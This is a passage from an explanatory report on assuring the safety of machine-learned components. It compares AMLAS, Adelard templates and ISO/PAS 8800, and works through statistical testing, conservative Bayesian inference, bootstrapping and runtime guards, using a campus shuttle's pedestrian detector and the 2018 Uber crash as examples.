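The two versions of AMLAS differ most here. In the 2021 guidance, the team predicts what could go wrong with the component's inputs and outputs, records it in a log of erroneous behaviour, and shows that the system will detect each problem and respond safely. The 2025 version begins with a log of assumptions about the component's hardware, software libraries and inputs. The team must then show that any difference in the hardware or software is harmless, that the integration tests pass, and that somebody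 will deal with any assumption that fails during service. A team using the 2025 version is more likely to catch a changed library, but the 2021 guidance gives more detail on what happens after a wrong output, so the team might keep the older log as well.

Paterson and colleagues also distinguish online monitoring, which checks whether the component still meets its requirements while the system is running, from offline monitoring, which checks whether those requirements are still the right ones. In their example, the team behind an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer found, after the system entered use, that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and no test against the original requirements would have revealed it. The team had to reconsider its hazard analysis from stage 1.

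### AMLAS in use

The closest published example for the hospital is SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case, built with AMLAS, for the system's trained component. The team came from a Swedish research institute, Lund University and four companies, so SMIRK also tests whether people outside York can follow the method. Paterson and colleagues report that the team stressed the importance of context and safety requirements, especially when combined with further evaluation in simulation. The team also found that AMLAS gave it a systematic way to repeat the stages as its understanding improved.

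SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator, so its safety case supports a claim about simulated pedestrians. The hospital could reuse the argument's structure and much of the reasoning about what a braking system needs from its detector, but not the test results.

Other teams have applied the method to very different tasks. One used it for the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and drug doses for patients with sepsis. The early stages were the hardest, because doctors, developers and safety engineers first had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. Another team built a complete argument for a satellite system that detects wildfires, based on the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. These examples show that teams can fill in the patterns for real problems, but not that the finished systems are safer than they would otherwise have been. Paterson and colleagues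 are still evaluating the method through case studies. They also say that nobody has settled how to set precise safety metrics for a trained component, or how to justify its data requirements on safety grounds.

### Adelard's templates

Adelard, the London consultancy behind the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, published *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* in 2021. AMLAS follows one trained component through its development, while Adelard's templates also deal with the system around it. They cover a sensor that relies on machine learning, a safety monitor, and changes to the system over time. For the shuttle, a team could use them to argue about the detector, the monitor that overrules it, and future updates.

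The templates also have places to record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and how much confidence each piece of evidence deserves. A team therefore has to write down the best objections to its own case. AMLAS has places for assumptions and justifications, but no standard place for objections.

Paterson and colleagues criticise these and other earlier templates for not explaining how to connect the argument to the work of developing a model. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, say that Adelard's templates have no overall scheme to ensure that a team has covered everything, and that filling them in by hand becomes harder as systems grow. They also criticise AMLAS for depending on manual work and concentrating on the period before deployment.

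Their solution divides the case into requirements, testing and the period after deployment. In each part, engineers consider six possible sources of trouble taken from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They enter the results in spreadsheets, and software is meant to draw the diagrams from them. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but a team can still overlook a hazard that belongs in one of the six categories.

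### The argument in ISO/PAS 8800

Carmakers have another reason to organise their arguments in a standard way. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, makes the assurance argument part of development. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the process starts with constructing the argument and defining safety requirements for the AI system, before moving on to data and model development. Engineers traditionally assembled the case at the end. Starting with the argument lets them find out what evidence they need while there is still time to collect it.

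The sources of the safety requirements include what the AI system is supposed to do, the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to it, the range of inputs it will receive, and any weaknesses that appear in operation. A carmaker could use AMLAS to produce much of this material, since the two processes cover similar matters in a similar order. Skoglund and colleagues applied the document, together with ISO 26262, to a model that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery, so its use is not limited to cameras and pedestrians.

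Werling and colleagues identify a serious limit of ISO/PAS 8800, which is that it assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They say this assumption is false for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. AMLAS has the same limit, but it is easier to see because its scoping pattern explicitly assumes that the requirements are right. Neither gives the hospital a way to get from an acceptable number of injuries to the number of pedestrians the detector may miss.

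### What patterns do for reviewers

Supporters say the main advantage of a pattern is that it makes omissions visible. If a team writes its safety case from scratch and forgets to ask whether the images match the campus, readers may not notice the gap. In the data pattern, the same omission leaves a claim about relevance with no support. The pattern works best if engineers fill it in as they develop the system, as AMLAS intends. Chen and colleagues note that people sometimes draw their diagrams to record decisions they have already made, when it may be too late to collect better data.

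Patterns also make it easier to compare systems. Suppose two suppliers offer the hospital a detector, and each structures its safety case differently. A reviewer might spend days working out that one supplier never says who labelled the images. If both used the same pattern, the reviewer could compare their accuracy claims directly. York's earlier patterns for conventional software had a similar purpose. They required the same basic safety claims for every program, so two cases differed only in how they supported those claims.

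Teams can also use a pattern to pass lessons from one project to the next. After the prostate system project, for example, someone could add a question about incomplete markings to a pattern for medical imaging, so that later teams would not have to discover the problem themselves. But someone has to maintain the patterns, and SCSC warns in its public catalogue that some need updating to match the current version of the notation.

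A fully completed argument pattern can still contain false statements, and the pattern's own reasoning can have gaps, which Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method tries to expose. Supporters of standard patterns can reply that reviewers will find a false statement more easily if it is where they expect to look.

### How often anyone tests the patterns

These advantages are plausible, but researchers have put more effort into proposing patterns than measuring their effects. Odu and colleagues reviewed 92 peer-reviewed studies published between 2003 and 2023. They asked how the field had developed, who worked in it and where it might go next, rather than whether patterns lead to better safety cases. They also excluded papers that presented a pattern without describing how anyone had used it, so their review cannot show how many published patterns remain untried. Only one of the 16 most-cited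 papers they list has the word "evaluation" in its title, which is a crude measure but consistent with the field's focus on proposing patterns.

The field is also concentrated at the University of York, which accounts for 65 authors in the review, about three times as many as the next institution. York's researchers know the subject best, but they are evaluating their own invention, which makes outside work such as SMIRK particularly valuable.

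In an earlier survey, *Assurance of System Safety*, Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) asked twelve questions about design and argument patterns, including what behaviour each pattern guarantees and which models describe it. The survey helps engineers choose a pattern but does not measure how well patterns work in practice.

The individual evaluations are mostly small:

- Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz, in *Assurance case patterns on line catalogue*, collected 45 patterns and tested the catalogue by restructuring one assurance case for medical devices.
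- *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) reports that master's students used an early version of a pattern in a practical course. An experiment with safety professionals was left for later.
- *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* describes two case studies and concludes that the patterns promise significant benefits to people who write safety cases in industry.

These studies show that people can use patterns and that some find them helpful. In a stronger test, several teams would each write a case for the same system, but only half would use a pattern. Assessors who did not know which teams had used it would then count the important omissions in each case. They would also need to look for hazards that the pattern does not mention, because a team that trusts the pattern may stop looking for hazards once it has filled in every part.

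## The case for statistical argument from tests and operation

An argument pattern has a slot for the detector's error rate, but the hospital's engineers still have to find the number. They can estimate it statistically by counting failures in tests or in service, without looking inside the network. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important than before. The hospital's claim of fewer than one miss in a thousand encounters already has the form a statistical argument needs.

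### The failure-free test rule

The test rule applies the calculation behind failure-free hours in a proven-in-use argument to separate encounters. A detector whose failure probability per demand is exactly b passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, and a worse detector is less likely to do so. For 95% confidence in b, the team runs enough tests to bring (1 − b)ⁿ down to 0.05, which gives

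n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b).

For small b this is close to 3/b, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − b) is about −b. When b is one in a thousand, the exact number is 2,995 tests.

This is practical for the shuttle. If it meets 60 pedestrians a day and a safety driver on board records any misses, the hospital needs about 50 days without a miss. The result holds only if those days resemble later service, the driver notices every miss, and one encounter doesn't affect the next.

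### When some tests fail

A learned detector will probably miss somebody in a long enough test, so the team should decide in advance how many misses it will accept. If it allows one, it needs about 4,740 tests to support the same claim, instead of 2,995 with no misses.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues work through a larger example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). They want 99.99% confidence that an imaginary detector misses at most two stop signs in a thousand. In a test on 100,000 images that each contain a stop sign, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, and the threshold is set below that to guard against a lucky selection of images.

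Kläs and colleagues then consider use outside the intended scope, a problem that more test images cannot solve. The detector is meant for public streets in Germany, but a driver may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test every such case, so they assume that the detector always fails outside its scope. If 0.05% of its use is out of scope, the tests must support a failure rate of 0.0015 instead of 0.002. By the same reasoning, if one encounter in a thousand on the campus involves something outside the tested scope, those encounters use up the hospital's whole allowance for failures, and no test result can support its claim.

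### Rates that are too low to test

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the strictness of the claim. To support a claim of one miss in a million encounters, the shuttle would need about 3 million encounters without a miss, which would take 137 years at 60 a day.

Civil aviation's usual requirement for critical systems is much stricter: no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, find this reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, and one that just meets the requirement still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Under the test rule, 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours.

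Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for an observer who knows only how long the system has run without failing. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to a further t hours without one. The odds of another failure-free period as long as the first are therefore even, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require observing a billion hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this to about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

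Fixing faults as testing reveals them brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that was tested and fixed in this way. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

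Regulators and standards treat statistical evidence differently. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation authorities accept proof that developers followed high-quality practices, and do not ask for a statistical demonstration that design faults are rare enough. The British nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good production and for independent checks that include statistical testing, but usually for systems with more modest targets that back each other up. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest reliability.

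### Driverless miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, applied the test rule to driving. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. According to Strigini (2021), 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

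Fleets have since grown much larger. Zhao and colleagues reported more than 20 million autonomous miles for Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. By its own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

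The total is close to RAND's figure, but it does not complete RAND's test, which counts only deaths and allows none. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths and serious injuries. RAND's test also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally update their cars during testing.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the record supports a much firmer claim about them. Waymo's safety page reports a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes up to March 2026, or 47 fewer crashes. This implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. A count of 3 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of up to 7.8 over the same distance. If the human benchmark is right and the crashes are independent, Waymo's rate is at most about a sixth of the human one. Quartz (2026) reports that the research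 has been peer reviewed, and that analysts see a limitation in the data because they come only from city roads that Waymo mapped beforehand.

The hospital has no such fleet, so it might consider counting events that happen more often than accidents, such as takeovers by a safety driver. Zhao and colleagues consider a falling trend in takeovers useful for planning a test programme, but they advise against basing a safety claim on it.

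### Conservative Bayesian inference

The test rule doesn't use anything the engineers knew before the first test. Its 95% is a classical confidence level, meaning that if the detector were worse than b, a clean run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the detector is good, which also depends on that earlier knowledge. Suppose only one detector in a hundred never fails, and the other 99 have a failure probability just above one in a thousand. About 5 of those 99 would also pass 2,995 tests by luck, so a detector that passed would have only about a 17% chance of being one that never fails.

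To calculate that probability, called Bayesian confidence, the assessor needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates before testing starts. Hardly anyone can defend a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues warn that people who choose one for mathematical convenience add assumptions they cannot justify, which strongly affect the answer when tests produce few or no failures.

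In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs they can defend. The simplest version uses one belief, held with confidence θ, that the failure probability is at most ε. This bound is stricter than b, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as the level the developers were aiming for. Infinitely many priors are consistent with the stated belief, so the assessor finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim and reports that confidence.

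The worst prior is fairly easy to work out. The share θ must lie somewhere between 0 and ε. The worst place for it is at ε itself, because a detector there is the least likely of these to pass all the tests, so a clean run does least to support it. The remaining share lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would make the claim true, so the worst place is just above b, where the claim is false but the detector still has its best chance of passing. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence in b after n failure-free tests:

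θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose the hospital's assessor is 80% confident that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it misses at most one in 1,000. The formula gives 1,731 tests. Among 10,000 such detectors, in the worst case, 8,000 have a failure probability of one in 10,000, and about 6,728 of these pass all 1,731 tests. The other 2,000 have a failure probability just above one in 1,000, and about 354 of them pass. Of the 7,082 that pass, 95% meet the one in 1,000 target. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the same three values for a vehicle that moves to a new setting.

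The answer depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence θ in one miss per 10,000 | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in one per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.8 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 830 |

An assessor with θ below about 0.56 needs more tests than the classical 2,995. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for RAND's driving claim. Supporting that claim would take 69 million miles without a death for an assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for one with 10%.

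No number of failure-free tests can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε. The assessor has not specified how likely such rates are, so the worst-case prior gives them zero probability. An assessor who can defend more prior beliefs can add them and get a less pessimistic answer. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

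A single failure can greatly increase the mileage that the conservative method requires. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the claimed rate is about 4 deaths per billion miles, one person has died, and θ is 0.9. The method then requires 3.9 billion miles, against 1.15 billion for an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely. The death changes which prior is worst. Under the new worst prior, cars that meet the developers' goal are so safe that they would almost never kill anyone. A death is then strong evidence that this car is not one of them, and only a very long record without another death can outweigh it.

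Also, no single prior is cautious for every purpose. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected number of failures. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who reuses the prior from one question for another will be too optimistic.

### Bootstrapping

Before starting a shuttle service, a hospital needs good reasons to expect the first few months to be safe. It does not need to know then that its shuttles will be safe for 30 years, because those first months will provide evidence about the next few. Engineers call this bootstrapping. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes it for airliners. A successful type may make 100 million flights or more, but flight tests before certification might supply only a thousand. The manufacturer therefore aims first for confidence in six months of service with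 a small fleet, then uses that record to support the next six months with a larger fleet.

The calculation starts with a prior confidence P that the system has no faults that could cause the failure in question. A fault-free system will never fail in this way. If the system does have faults, let x be the chance that it would nevertheless get through the first n hours. After n clean hours, the probability of another kn without a failure is

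[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest probability. This is an intermediate value, because faults that cause frequent failures would probably have appeared already, and those that cause very rare failures would probably stay hidden for the next period too. With P = 0.95 and k = 10, the worst case is a system that fails about once every 4n hours, and the formula still gives at least a 96% probability of another 10n hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who has no prior knowledge, could give only a 1 in 11 chance of this, or about 9%.

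Most of that confidence comes from the prior, P, rather than from the hours observed. Bishop and colleagues list the prior an assessor needs for 95% confidence in further safe operation. A prior of 0.82 is enough for a future period as long as the one already observed. A period ten times as long requires 0.93, and one a hundred times as long requires 0.95, which is almost the same as the confidence the assessor wants to reach.

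A growing fleet more quickly uses up the operating hours that its evidence covers. If a manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and k = 10 gives confidence for a future period only 2.3 times as long as the period so far. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot with 5 vehicles that runs for two years, with enough prior confidence for k = 5. If production then starts at 10 vehicles a month, the evidence covers only the next 10 months. If the manufacturer instead builds 3 a month for the first year, the evidence always covers at least about the next 15 months. The operator can therefore control its risk by choosing how fast to expand.

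According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, rejects bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated mileage, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. He also objects that early users face more risk than later ones, since they travel when the evidence is weakest. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but argue that this is ethically acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start, and safe operation then allows the estimate to fall.

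The strength of this reply depends on how well justified the prior is. If the assessor claimed 95% confidence in freedom from faults but the evidence justified only 50%, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours could be 40% instead of 4%. The first passengers would have faced a risk that nobody had judged tolerable, and so would the pedestrians, who had not chosen to take part.

Bootstrapping also assumes nothing goes wrong. When something does, aviation authorities require airlines and manufacturers to report it, investigate it and correct the fault. In extreme cases, the authorities ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

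### Where a prior could come from

For conventional software, the prior comes mainly from the design, a source that a learned component lacks. A prior belief that the shuttle's detector is free of faults would also be plainly false. Bishop and colleagues expect that freedom from faults will be a reasonable starting assumption for some automated vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as a heavy truck in a mine, but not for cars sold for use on any public road. The hospital's assessor would have to use the version with ε and find some evidence for θ.

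One possible source is the developer's track record. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers hoped after long use. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it before, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. They think this is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in a way that matters, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity. Few suppliers of pedestrian detectors will have ten earlier products with long service records.

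The assessor could also rely on simulation, laboratory tests and driving on closed circuits. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, such evidence suggests an accident rate near that of human drivers, but the decision maker is only 80% confident in that rate because the simulations may be unrealistic. With that prior, Bishop and colleagues consider the bootstrapping calculation a fair approximation for a short early period with only test vehicles. Zhao and colleagues base their figure of 90% mostly on a simple safety system without machine learning that backs up the learned parts.

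People who set these numbers should remember how wrong experts have been. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software, though expensive and thoroughly checked, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

### The cell-based model

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, show how to get prior evidence from the trained network itself. Their method is for classifiers, networks that assign each input to a category, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". It estimates the probability that the network misclassifies an input drawn at random from real use.

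The team first divides the space of possible inputs into cells, each small enough that every input in it should have the same correct answer. It then estimates how often real inputs will fall into each cell (the operational profile). Next, it estimates what proportion of the inputs in each cell the network gets wrong. Finally, it multiplies the two estimates for each cell and adds up the results.

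Real cells are tiny, but three large ones can show the arithmetic. Suppose 90% of the shuttle's encounters are with people walking in daylight, and the detector misses 0.02% of them. Another 9.5% are with people walking at dusk, of which it misses 0.2%. The last 0.5% are with wheelchair users at dusk, of which it misses 5%. The total miss rate is 0.00062, or about 6 misses in 10,000 encounters, and wheelchair users at dusk contribute the most to it. If they actually make up 1.5% of encounters and daylight walkers 89%, the total rises to 0.0011, and the hospital's claim is false even though the network hasn't changed.

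Dong and colleagues compare the network's answers with the correct one, so their method catches a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell, which a robustness proof would miss. They also measure how many inputs in a cell the network gets wrong, not just whether it gets any wrong. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, and published their code and data.

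The number of cells is a serious obstacle. Even for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, dividing the range of each pixel in two makes 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with more than 230 digits. A team can examine only a sample of them, so the result carries statistical uncertainty as well as any error in the operational profile. An assessor who uses it to set θ should therefore choose a cautious value. The images also need to be different from those in the final tests, or the assessor will count the same evidence twice.

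## The case for resting the claim on guards rather than on the learned component

The statistical argument works best when an assessor has good reason to trust the system before testing starts. Assessors have little reason to trust a learned detector in this way. They have more reason to trust a simple conventional guard that stops the shuttle when the detector is wrong, because engineers can understand the guard's design. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the safety claim to rest on such guards.

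### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective. In its pure form, the assurance case takes no credit for the learned component, so the argument has to hold however badly that component performs. They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to justify confidence in the learned component itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions, and in its pure form gives it full credit.

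Many positions lie between these two. An assessor might accept, on test evidence, that the shuttle's detector misses at most one pedestrian in a thousand, and rely on a guard for the rest. Engineers have long treated off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

The main argument for guards is that their task is easier. To verify a detector before use, engineers must show that it works in every situation it could meet, while a guard only has to check the situations that actually occur.

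In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI". They argue that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes, and that attempts to make AI trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. Their longer report, however, finds merit in both perspectives and accepts that systems such as self-driving cars need both, because a guard on an open road also has to perceive its surroundings. A supporter of making AI trustworthy can reply that somebody must still assure a learned component.

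### How a guarded system works

Any system that acts on the world needs a model of it. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this into a local model, which records what is around the system now, and a domain model, which describes how those things behave. In a guarded shuttle, the process would run as follows:

1. Sensors and perception software build the local model: the shuttle is moving at 4 metres per second and a pedestrian is standing 5 metres ahead.
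2. The domain model predicts what could happen next, using facts such as walking speeds and the shuttle's stopping distance of 6 metres.
3. The main system proposes an action, such as continuing at the same speed.
4. The guard checks the proposal against a safety rule, for example that the shuttle must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest object.
5. If the proposal passes, the shuttle carries it out. Here it fails, so the guard overrides it and applies a fallback, which is to brake.

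Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe three kinds of fallback. The system can stop, switch to a backup, or continue more cautiously, such as at a lower speed. Stopping suits a shuttle but not an aeroplane in flight.

Engineers can write the rule and the stopping-distance formula by hand and verify both by conventional methods. The local model is the difficult part, because the check is useful only if the model includes the pedestrian.

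### Guards with and without learned perception

Some guards need no machine learning. Suppose an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft crosses the boundary. The safety claim then doesn't depend on the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system assuredly guarded.

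A self-driving car is harder to guard because its safety depends on where other people are. A guard that takes this information from the car's main perception system will miss every pedestrian that the main system misses. Designers can give the guard its own sensors and neural network, but they cannot simply multiply the two failure probabilities to get the probability that both systems miss a pedestrian, since both networks may tend to miss the same people.

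Yang and Wang tested a guard that watches a learned detector's outputs. The rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times, and the guard caught 29 of the failures. In one of the failures it caught, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the guard raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had vanished.

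In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang blame a gap in the rule and propose a new rule that the detector must never label a pedestrian as a statue. In a simulator, this can be checked against data on which objects are pedestrians. On a road, the monitor would need another way to identify them, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

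### What the Uber car's software predicted

The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows why a correct check on a wrong local model gives no protection. As the car's software kept reclassifying the woman, it also kept changing its prediction of where she would go. The investigation by the NTSB, the American agency for transport accidents, recorded both:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
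|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

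Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

A guard with perfect logic that checked the car's plans against these predictions would have found nothing in the way until 1.5 seconds before impact, and would have let the car continue at about 44 miles per hour. At 1.5 seconds it would have accepted a plan to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres from her, and would have needed nearly 27 metres to stop with the hardest braking its software allowed.

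The software then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The car had a separate Volvo emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

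The crash also provides evidence for the trustworthiness perspective. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Volvo's system would have begun braking only 1.4 seconds before impact. Better perception can therefore give a car much more time to brake than a last-second guard can. But Uber knew which crash its new software had to avoid, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. Some of the faults were also in hand-written rules, such as the one that discarded the woman's earlier positions, and a conventional design review might have found them.

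### A guard that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes claim that a very simple guard will probably never fail, which is a stronger claim than a low failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed how much this claim adds to the case for a system's reliability. The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, whose hardware backup was much simpler than its 100,000 lines of protection software.

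The argument concerns a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B, the guard, counts as perfect if it never fails critically, however long it operates, and p_B is the probability that it is not perfect.

The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect guard never fails, so a system failure requires channel A to fail and the guard to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect guard fails every time channel A does. Whether the guard is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, and it has no bearing on whether channel A fails on this particular demand. The probability of both is therefore the product, which gives

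P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If the shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand and the guard has a 5% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 encounters. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 60,000 encounters without a failure, or nearly three years at 60 a day.

This result depends on the guard being simple enough for perfection to be believable. Littlewood and Rushby would look for a mathematical proof that the program meets a precise specification, good reasons to think the specification is right, and tests without a failure. A single test failure would disprove the claim of perfection. They consider values of p_B between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A guard with learned perception is almost certainly imperfect,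 so its p_B is close to 1 and the bound is no better than the detector's failure rate.

The channels also must not share a cause of failure. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for faults that would defeat both channels, which makes the bound approximately C + p_A × p_B. The shuttle's detector and guard use the same brakes. If those brakes fail on one demand in 10,000, the bound rises from 0.00005 to 0.00015, and the brakes account for most of it.

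Uncertainty about the two probabilities can raise the bound too. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are either very good, with p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.01, or rather poor, with p_A = 0.0019 and p_B = 0.09, and finds both equally likely. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.05, but the average of the products is 0.000086, not 0.00005. Littlewood and Rushby cite a rule that avoids this problem by multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.001, and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.05, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.00005.

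No amount of testing can distinguish a perfect guard from one that fails extremely rarely. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some tiny value ε. If p_B is now the chance that the guard falls short of this standard, the bound becomes ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B. With ε at one in 100,000, the shuttle's figure rises only from 0.00005 to about 0.00006.

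### An emergency brake for the shuttle

Suppose the hospital fits the shuttle with a laser rangefinder that measures the distance to the nearest object straight ahead. A short conventional program brakes whenever that distance falls below 7 metres. The shuttle can stop within 6 metres, so it will stop in time for anyone standing in its path whom the detector has missed. This guard brakes for any object the laser can detect, so it doesn't need to recognise wheelchair users at dusk.

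The guard cannot help a person who steps out from behind the parked van, because that person is still too close. The engineers therefore also need the lower speed limit there, which a second guard could enforce from a map.

People who walk in from the side are a harder problem. Someone who starts 8 metres ahead of the shuttle and 2 metres to the side of its path, and walks towards the path at 1.4 metres per second, will enter it when the shuttle is only 2.3 metres away. A good detector would have picked them up before then, but the rangefinder covers only the area straight ahead.

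These gaps can matter more than faults in the guard's program. If one in five of the people the detector misses walks in from the side like this, the guard does not protect them, and they contribute 0.0002 to the failure probability. The other four-fifths add at most 0.0008 × 0.05 = 0.00004. The bound is then 0.00024, nearly five times the earlier one, and proving the program perfect would reduce it only to 0.0002. Littlewood and Rushby make the general point that perfection applies to the program that checks a property, but how well the property matches the real danger varies from one demand to the next.

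Some hazards are not forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report that San Francisco recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis obstructed emergency services. On a hospital campus, a shuttle that stops in front of an ambulance could cause a death without hitting anyone.

The emergency brake could make that hazard worse, because it will sometimes stop the shuttle for a drifting plastic bag, and any needless stop may throw a standing passenger to the floor. Widening the laser's view to detect people at the side would also make the shuttle brake for people walking safely along the pavement.

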